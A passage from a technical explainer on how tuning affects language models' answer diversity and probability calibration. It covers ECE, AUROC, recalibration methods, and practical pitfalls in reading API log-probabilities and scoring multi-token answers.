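They want tuning to change the second factor but not the first. During pre-training, they put a description of the topic, genre and other features before each document. During SFT, they put the description between the prompt and the answer and mask it from the loss. The probabilities of masked tokens can still drift, but the drift seems to have been small. On stories, a 2.5B model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap between the standard tuned model and the base model.

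Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to RLHF for departing from a chosen distribution over perspectives. In theory, this moves the log-odds between perspectives part of the way from the RLHF optimum to the target and leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective unchanged. If RLHF would give a 99/1 split and the target is 60/40, moving the log-odds halfway gives 92/8, and moving them 90% of the way gives about 70/30. Their practical version applies the penalty to answers pooled over many prompts, so a model could meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the prompts and the other side on the rest. The probabilities for any single prompt would then still show no split.

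Prompting takes less work than any of these. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write several answers with a probability for each. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they can differ from its log-probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models can describe distributions that they can't sample from, which is a reason to let the model state the distribution and have a program sample from it.

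Asking a model to write probabilities alongside its answers may add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this kind of prompt with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possibilities when asked for probabilities and 92.4% when not. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without. The test did not measure whether the stated probabilities were right.

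### When a narrow distribution is useful

In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an AI judge preferred the stories of Think and Instruct to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the effective number of distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who asks for a story usually wants one good one, and a person who reads only one sample would not notice the reduced variety.

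Even when a user can sample many times, a model with more varied answers isn't always more accurate. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, to about 80%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, but Think was already at 93%.

The harm is clearer across many users. Lovering and colleagues describe a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Each user gets a reasonable suggestion, but the other restaurants are never recommended. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default if context can override it, as when an assistant suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan.

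*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give either varied answers or its normal ones. The system prompt can assign the model a numbered role, and reinforcement learning rewards an answer for differing from those of the other roles, provided it is good enough. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades, and the trained model, using the roles, gave 40. Without a role, the model answers normally, which suits questions with one correct answer, such as Einstein's birthday.

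## Whether the probability of an answer is the chance that it is correct

A question about Einstein's birthday has one correct answer, so a model's probabilities can only express uncertainty about which answer is right. If a model gives "14 March" a probability of 0.7, that one question can't show whether 0.7 was appropriate, because the answer is either right or wrong. Testing calibration means checking, over many questions, whether about 70% of the answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct.

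When a question has several correct answers, the probability a model gives an answer is not the chance that the answer is correct. For example, there are 74 composite numbers between 1 and 100. If a model asked to name one picks among them with equal probability, it gives each a probability of about 0.014, although every one is correct.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

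$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95, and 80 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15, and so is the expected calibration error (ECE). If the model also gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.60, and 70 of those are right, the second gap is 0.10 and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.125. The average confidence (0.775) is close to the average accuracy (0.75), but ECE averages the absolute gaps, so overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

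Errors can still cancel inside a bin. The 100 answers at 0.95 might be 50 on geography, all of them right, and 50 on chemistry, with only 30 right. The ECE would be the same, but someone who asked only about chemistry would get wrong answers much more often than the ECE suggests.

### Early measurements on exam questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each question listed lettered options, and the model answered with a letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included worked examples.

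The letters matter because the model doesn't have to divide one answer's probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and many longer versions.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing four options is easier than judging whether any of them is right, which may explain part of the drop. But when Kadavath and colleagues showed the largest model one answer at a time and asked whether it was true, its probabilities were again well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where they were too extreme. So some of the poor calibration was probably specific to the phrase "none of the above".

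The largest models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular mistakes, when the prompt listed the answer options. A calibrated model can still get many of these questions wrong, as long as it assigns only moderate probabilities to the popular mistakes.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined RLHF policies trained from the same base models. The policies' calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three different evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed the same deterioration in a stronger model, whose probabilities on MMLU questions closely matched its accuracy before tuning but matched it less well afterward.

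### Why next-token training produces calibration

You would expect a model to be calibrated when the whole answer is one letter, because it is trained with a proper scoring rule on text in which the correct letter usually follows the question. It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated when it answers in sentences, since the loss is computed on tokens, not meanings.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1, group the answers that mean the same thing, and define the model's confidence as the fraction of answers in the largest group. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.

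Suppose that on some set of questions the model's top answer has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the average loss per question falls by

$$0.6 \ln \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.4 \ln \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if reweighting its top answer, by an amount that depends only on its confidence, cannot lower the loss. They assume that base training makes any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

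Whether it is easy depends on how the network can carry it out. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability at the first token, before the answer is complete. For a correction of size $\tau$ to the log-odds of the top answer, the new probability of a token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token}) \left[ 1 + (e^{\tau} - 1) \, g \right]$$

where $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing from that token will end up as the top answer. This is the formula for single tokens under reinforcement learning, with the correction in place of the reward. In the example $\tau$ is −0.44, and the bracket is 0.64 for a token that commits to the top answer and 1 for a token that rules it out. A token such as "It's", which leaves the answer open at $g = 0.7$, gets 0.75. That is also the average over all tokens, so "It's" keeps its old probability after rescaling.

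The network must therefore estimate $g$ from the start. This requires predicting which answer it is likely to give, not which answer is correct. This seems feasible for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation whose result depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. The model was well calibrated where the add-on learned to do this well. The add-on did poorly, and calibration was poor, in the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The test covered 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K, so it supports the account but doesn't rule out others.

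The main experiment included over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two mathematics and two factual datasets. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

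Nakkiran and colleagues compared calibration at three stages of training: the base Mistral-7B, a version trained with SFT, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, but the comparison covers only one base model and one set of tuning data.

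The theory covers only questions like those in the training text, where popular mistakes can be the most likely answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA would not contradict it.

### What a reward for correct answers does to confidence

Take a set of questions that a model can't tell apart, on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Cross-entropy training leads to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Now reward the model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

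$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy always answers A, with a probability of 1, and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.40 although the reward contained no mistakes. This average reward is the improper linear score from the discussion of base training.

The overconfidence comes with higher accuracy. If A has a 60% chance of being correct and B has a 40% chance, a model that samples them in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time.

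A KL penalty limits the effect. If the reference model is calibrated and A is right with probability $p$, the best policy's log-odds for A are

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p - 1}{\beta}$$

The table shows the result for $\beta = 1/3$, and what a temperature of 2.5 then does to it.

| Chance that A is right | Probability of A after training | At a temperature of 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
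| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

A single temperature corrects most of the distortion here. Near even odds, the first term is about $2(2p - 1)$, so adding $3(2p - 1)$ multiplies the log-odds by about 2.5. This may partly explain why a single temperature worked for Kadavath and colleagues, although their policies were trained on human preferences rather than exam answers. Without a penalty, the log-odds have no finite optimum and keep growing as training continues. How large they get depends on how often similar questions appeared in training, so there is no reason to expect one temperature to suit every question.

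*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a similar argument for PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) and GRPO, and extends it to DPO, whose loss sets no target for the probability itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a binary reward is the same whether a model answers with 51% or 99% confidence. This is true for a single correct answer, which gets a reward of 1 either way. Over many samples, though, any shift of probability towards the answer more likely to be correct raises the average reward.

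*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) finds that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whether or not the answers are correct, so RLHF trains the policy to state high confidence.

Benchmarks may push in the same direction. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports an argument by Kalai and others (2025) that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who train or select models by these scores get models that guess. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

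This scoring change would help with abstention more than with the probabilities. On questions where A is right 80% of the time, the best policy under the new scoring still gives A a probability of 1.

### The size of the effect in recent models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures ECE on MMLU for six pairs of base and tuned models. It tests each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of the prompt format. The last column gives the share of questions the tuned model got wrong with the chat template.

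| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, plain prompt | Tuned ECE, chat template | Answers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the tuned models with a plain prompt. Using the chat template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose from 68.1% for the base models to 71.8% for the tuned models with a plain prompt and 72.9% with the chat template. Tuning therefore made these models more accurate, but made their probabilities a less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct.

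After tuning, the larger model in each family has the lower ECE, but this doesn't mean that it gives its answers lower probabilities. A model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models come close to this at both sizes, so the larger ones have a lower ECE mostly because they make fewer mistakes. For the two tuned Llama models, the ECE is about half the error rate.

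Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE that covers the probabilities of all four options, but by that definition a fully confident Gemma 3 4B would score only about 0.21. The published figures look more like the error on the chosen answer alone, which is how they are interpreted in the table above.

They suspected that the template matters because it marks some text as the model's own. To test this, they put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that language models had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's, which the role markers in a chat template now provide.

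### When SFT causes overconfidence

The evidence on how SFT affects calibration is mixed. The SFT version of Mistral-7B was better calibrated than the DPO version. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned with DPO was significantly overconfident, and further fine-tuning improved its calibration. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and others name instruction tuning, and synthetic data in particular, as a main cause of miscalibration.

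Training with cross-entropy produces calibrated probabilities only while the loss on new examples is near its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident and base language models aren't. People who train classifiers care about the error rate and keep training after the loss on test images has begun to rise, while people who pre-train language models watch the held-out loss and stop when it starts to rise.

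SFT is often closer to the classifier case. In the repetition experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, held-out loss rose over many passes while benchmark accuracy improved. The earlier example of a memorising model shows the effect on calibration. Trained without any reward, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to a style that matched the demonstrators' choice 68% of the time, a gap of 0.31.

Label smoothing is a common way to limit this. Instead of giving the demonstrated token a target of 1, training gives it $1 - \varepsilon$ and spreads $\varepsilon$ evenly over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the token's true frequency is $p$, the loss is then lowest at

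$$q = (1 - \varepsilon) \, p + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}$$

With smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the memorising model would stop at about 0.90 and its gap would shrink to 0.22. But the model would also give 0.90 to tokens that really are certain, where it should give 1. An answer made up of ten such tokens would have a probability of 0.35 instead of 1. Smoothing therefore moves every probability towards the middle, including those that were right, and for long answers the resulting underconfidence can easily exceed the original overconfidence. Stopping training before the held-out loss rises addresses the cause, but it may give up the gains in accuracy that made developers train for longer.

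### Chain of thought

All these tests become harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's reasoning samples for some question end in answer A and 40% in answer B, and that by the end of its reasoning the model always gives the answer it has reached a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of A is a sum over the possible reasoning texts $r$:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x) \, P(A \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

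The log-probability of the answer token is −0.01, whichever answer the model gives. This is accurate as a prediction of text, since a paragraph that concludes "so it must be B" nearly always continues with B. But the uncertainty was in which reasoning the model would write, and the answer token comes after that reasoning. If A is correct, the model is right in about 60% of its samples, yet the answer token has a probability of 0.99 in every sample, right or wrong.

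The overall probability can also be misleading. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they used chain of thought on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. In the example, 0.60 is a good estimate of the chance that a single sample is correct, but it is too low for the majority answer, which might be right on 97% of such questions.

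As the theory explains, calibration failed here because the model can't predict the outcome of its reasoning before writing it. The same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately. Tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level problems, so the direction of the error depends on the questions.

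### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Badly calibrated probabilities can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 0.999 to each of its five right answers and 0.99 to each of its five wrong ones. Its ECE is about 0.49, but a threshold of 0.995 would separate the two groups perfectly. Conversely, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.80 has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

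The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a random ranking. Xie and colleagues measured it for five tuned models on seven tasks. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, they rescaled the probabilities of the valid labels to sum to 1. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

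Average AUROC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.81, but average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, GLM-4 9B and Gemma 3 12B ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82, but their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.200. GLM's low ECE suggests that a tuned model isn't necessarily overconfident on every kind of question. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) likewise report that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict correctness.

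This is consistent with the reinforcement learning example, where training raised a probability of 0.60 to 0.73 and one of 0.90 to 0.99. Training keeps the probabilities in the same order, but the differences between the highest ones become very small.

For many uses, it is enough that right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Xie and colleagues retrained a model for better calibration, then had it look up documents only for the questions on which its confidence was low. It recovered 95% of the possible accuracy gain on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 58% of the lookups. Setting a threshold like this requires some questions with known answers, but it doesn't require each probability to equal the chance that the answer is correct. With an AUROC of 0.8, though, a right answer would still rank below a wrong one in a fifth of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

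### Ways to repair the probabilities

Adjusting the temperature is the simplest correction. You fit one number on questions with known answers, and the model's choice of answer never changes. This works best when all the probabilities are too extreme by a similar factor. It can't help much when the model gives the same probability to answers that are more and less likely to be correct. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Any correction that uses only the raw confidence must give all of a model's answers at 1.0 the same new confidence.

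Confidence can still match accuracy on average after recalibration. The paper's recalibration method first transforms the raw confidence. With this method, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions was at most 0.048 on every benchmark. Averaged across models, ECE was below 0.05 on most benchmarks and 0.074 on the worst, a set of medical questions.

Repeated sampling suits chain of thought because it estimates the overall probability of an answer instead of its probability after one piece of reasoning. The estimate is rough unless you draw many samples. With 50 samples and a true probability of 0.60, the standard error is 0.07. Sampling also can't recover uncertainty that tuning has removed from the distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence this way, and most of the tuned models they tested were still overconfident.

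Asking the model to judge a finished answer gives mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues found that base models' probabilities of "true" for their own answers were poorly calibrated without worked examples and reasonably calibrated with them. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped further, especially for short answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models on MMLU without worked examples, asking the model to judge its answer gave an average ECE of 0.10 for base models and 0.29 for tuned models with a chat template.

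Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its model probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.61 for percentages that tuned models stated in the chat format, which seems to contradict this, but they asked about all four options in turn, three of which are wrong. A model that replied "100%" every time would have an ECE of 0.75, so this test penalizes a tendency to agree much more than asking only about the model's own best answer would. The 2023 result is also about models that are now old, so neither result is much evidence of how reliable a current model's stated confidence is.

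Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident the model is in it. This lowered average ECE by 0.10 when they used the probability of "true" and by 0.18 when they used stated percentages. Part of the improvement may come from the model being less confident in every answer, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With three wrong options for every right one, any general drop in an overconfident model's confidence will reduce the error.

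More training can also restore calibration. Xie and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on their seven tasks and on questions about whether its answers were correct. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88, so the training did more than rescale the old probabilities. For mathematics and trivia they trained on the model's own correct answers, because training on the original GSM8K solutions cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 83.1%. The tests came from the same seven tasks as the training data, so calibration might improve less on other kinds of question.

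Developers can instead change the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* trains a reward model to prefer low stated confidence when an answer is wrong. Where a program can check the answer, a reward can score the stated confidence directly. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$ along with its answer and earns

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

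The choice of score matters here. With the logarithmic score in place of the squared one, the best average reward would be

$$p + p \ln p + (1 - p) \ln (1 - p)$$

which is negative for any $p$ below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so on hard questions the model would do better to write nonsense and disown it. The squared score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1. Even then, the reward calibrates only the number that the model writes. The answer's own token probability still rises towards 1, and so does the probability of the tokens that spell out "60%".

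## Reading log-probabilities in practice

Before using a log-probability, you need to know whether the software calculated it before or after adjusting the model's probabilities for sampling. Programs that run language models usually make several such adjustments before drawing a token. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, reports values from before it applies temperature and penalties.

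With the toy logits 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, the program would draw the top token 87% of the time. The reported log-probability would still be −0.41, or a probability of 66.5%. Someone who compared this value with the token's frequency in the samples might wrongly conclude that the software was broken.

vLLM can also report values from after every adjustment, including top-k and top-p truncation, which discard all but the likeliest tokens. If truncation kept only the top two toy tokens, the third would have a log-probability of minus infinity. The raw values suit questions about the model, and the processed ones suit questions about what the program will print. The default changed with vLLM's current engine, so log-probabilities from older experiments may come from a different stage.

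OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces (APIs), doesn't state the stage at which the returned log-probabilities are computed. The example code in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived tutorial, sets the temperature to 0, which would push the top token's probability to 1 if the values were computed after temperature is applied. But some of the top tokens have probabilities of 0.49 or 0.62, so the values seem to be computed before temperature is applied, at least for gpt-4o-mini.

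OpenAI's API returns at most 20 alternatives per position and assigns a log-probability of −9999 to any generated token outside the top 20. This placeholder means only that the token was less likely than the twentieth alternative, so including it in a sum or an average would ruin the result.

The same interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model writes, so it can't directly score existing text, such as a newspaper article or a pair of test sentences. vLLM can also return log-probabilities for the prompt, which makes this kind of scoring possible with any open model it runs.

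### Forced formats and hidden reasoning

Many applications force the output into a fixed format, such as a list of permitted answers. At each step, the software usually removes the tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. When answers are several tokens long, this can reverse which of two answers is more probable.

Suppose the permitted answers are "Paris" and "New York". The model starts with "Paris" 20% of the time and with "New" 50% of the time, but continues "New" with "York" only 10% of the time. Without the restriction, it would write "Paris" with probability 0.20 and "New York" with probability 0.05. The restriction raises the probability of "New" to 0.71 at the first step and then leaves "York" as the only permitted continuation, so "New York" ends up with probability 0.71 and "Paris" with 0.29. Scoring each complete answer without the restriction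 avoids this reversal.

If a model reasons before it answers, the answer's log-probability is also conditional on that reasoning, which the user may not see. The log-probability can then be close to 0 for whichever answer the reasoning reached, as in the earlier chain-of-thought example.

### Which models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's older chat models return log-probabilities, but OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's API to repeat the GPT-4o measurements by Lovering et al. and Jang et al.

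Support for log-probabilities is inconsistent in later models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the original GPT-5 models reject requests for them with an error that they are unsupported for reasoning models. GPT-5.1 returned the printed token's log-probability and up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the printed token's value, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error. In a later test, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

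According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do no reasoning by default and can return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. OpenAI also offers a no-reasoning setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but doesn't list one for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same rule applies to these models, then of the two, only Terra could return log-probabilities. EvoLink, which sells access to models, says that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for log-probabilities, but OpenAI's reference page doesn't address this.

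The evidence for Google's models is older. A user asked about gemini-2.0-flash on Google's developer forum (Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*) and was told that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. This doesn't establish whether Google's native interface returns them, or whether newer models support them.

An open model is usually better for research because you can see every token's probability, score any text, and often run the base version too.

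### A printed token with a probability near zero

Reported log-probabilities can be misleading. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user had asked GPT-4.1 to score a text from 1 to 10. The model printed 8 almost every time, but the reported probability of "8" was about $10^{-11}$, and that of "7" was about 1,600 times higher.

The nine tokens the user listed had a total probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. These can't be the nine most likely tokens at any position, because even in a vocabulary of a million tokens, the most likely one must have a probability of at least one in a million. Either the list left out tokens with nearly all the probability, or the numbers were not next-token probabilities.

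One person suggested that the user had read the wrong position. The output was JSON, where a space can come before the number, and that space may be a separate token with a probability near 1. The same person tested GPT-4.1 on a yes-or-no question about fruit and got ordinary probabilities of 0.905 for "no" and 0.095 for "yes". Nobody in the thread established the cause.

Rescaling the probabilities of "7" and "8" to sum to 1 would have hidden the problem, because "7" would have received 0.9994, which looks like a confident score of 7. It is therefore worth checking that the reported tokens form the printed text when joined, and that the listed probabilities at the position you use sum to close to 1.

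The same thread also shows how much formatting matters. After the respondent rewrote the instructions and added a space to the JSON, the answer's probability was 0.998.

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For example, a model asked to name the composer of a piece might give "Mozart", a single token, a probability of 0.30, and the three tokens of "Johann Sebastian Bach" probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95.

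| Answer | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Average per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozart | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Johann Sebastian Bach | 0.17 | −1.77 | −0.59 |

The sum favours Mozart, while the average favours Bach. The sum measures how often the model would write exactly this answer, and it tends to penalise long answers because each extra token can only lower it. The average removes that penalty but overcorrects here, since "Sebastian" and "Bach" are almost certain to follow "Johann" and so provide little evidence about who wrote the piece. OpenAI recommends the sum for the joint probability and mentions the average as a common way to choose the best of several generated texts. For short answers to a factual question, the sum is easier to defend, because the average isn't the logarithm of any answer's probability and would change if another tokeniser split the name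 differently.

Comparing sums can still give the wrong composer, because the model might also write just "Bach". If that has a probability of 0.15, the two ways of naming Bach total 0.32, which is more than Mozart's 0.30. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021. They argued that it makes models look worse than they are, because a benchmark usually lists only one wording of each answer.

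Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change the result. Nobody can list every synonym, but the synonyms can't have more probability than the listed options leave over. If the top two options have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and all the options together have a probability of $M$, competition can't change the model's choice when

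$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other answers. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by the probability it has without the question:

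$$\text{score}(\ell) = \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the option and $x$ is the question. The score for an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" then depends on how much the question raises its probability. The score isn't a probability, and it doesn't give the total probability over all wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it also penalizes options that correctly answer many different questions, because those options have a high probability to begin with.

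In the paper's tests of six models, the correction always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but it usually reduced accuracy for the strongest tuned models. The paper recommends asking base models the question alone and applying the correction. For tuned models, it recommends listing lettered options and using the letters' probabilities without the correction.

This advice is now mostly outdated. The study used models from the GPT-3 generation and had no properly matched pair of base and tuned versions. Kadavath and colleagues' largest base models already handled lettered options well, and the training data for newer base models often includes many multiple-choice questions. It makes sense to try both formats on a current base model before choosing one.

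### Probability outside the options

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.30, option B 0.10, and all other text 0.60. Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. A reader who sees only the rescaled numbers would think the model is likely to answer A, when it is more likely to write something other than A or B.

Under the rule for competing wordings, synonyms could reverse that preference, because the leftover probability of 0.60 exceeds the 0.20 gap between the options. If synonyms of B held 0.25 of the leftover, B's total would be 0.35, above A's 0.30. The rest of the leftover might belong to a refusal, an objection to the question, or an opening such as "The answer is", which could lead to either option.

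The total probability of the answer options mostly measures whether the model has recognised the format, not whether it understands the question. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing models the answer options without the question raised this total from about 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more percentage points but improved accuracy by about 12.

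Rescaling can be the right choice when the leftover probability has a known cause. In one example from OpenAI's tutorial, gpt-4o-mini had to complete "My least favorite TV". The most likely first tokens were "show", at 0.56, and "My", at 0.44. The tuned model often starts its reply by repeating the user's sentence, which seems a better explanation for the low confidence than the tutorial's, uncertainty about what the user will write. Excluding the replies that begin with "My" raises the probability of "show" to over 0.99.

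The 0.56 is the correct probability that the assistant's reply starts with "show", but the 0.99 is closer to what an autocomplete program needs. It is best to report the raw total along with the rescaled shares, so that readers can see what each number measures. A base model would avoid this problem because it continues the sentence directly.

### Judging grammaticality

Linguists test a model's knowledge of grammar by comparing two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The letters from my aunt are late" and "The letters from my aunt is late". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A base model suits this test because the test depends on predicting which sentence is more likely in ordinary writing, and tuning tends to distort those predictions.

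The right quantity for comparing the grammar of two sentences is the difference between their total log-probabilities. If the totals are −21.0 and −23.5, the first sentence is about 12 times as probable, though this doesn't make it 12 times as likely to be grammatical. One sentence's total can't show whether that sentence is grammatical, since a correct sentence about an obscure subject can easily be less probable than a common mistake. The two sentences need to differ only in grammar, because differences in meaning, word frequency or length would also affect the totals.

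An alternative to comparing log-probabilities is to ask a tuned model which sentence is correct. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods and found that models' answers were generally a worse measure of linguistic knowledge than their probabilities. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule. Kuribayashi and colleagues found the same contrast when they asked models to rank words by reading difficulty.

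Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and current tuned models are probably much better at answering explicit questions about grammar. But their answers would still measure a different ability than the probabilities do. A useful check is to score the same pairs with the tuned version and see whether the ranking changes.

### Detecting machine-written text

Text from a tuned model is unusually predictable, especially for the model that wrote it, so a detector can flag documents with low perplexity. In Sui's tests on *New Yorker* stories, tuning widened the gap in surprisal between human and machine sentences for most models, so the signal is usually strongest when you score the text with the tuned model you suspect wrote it.

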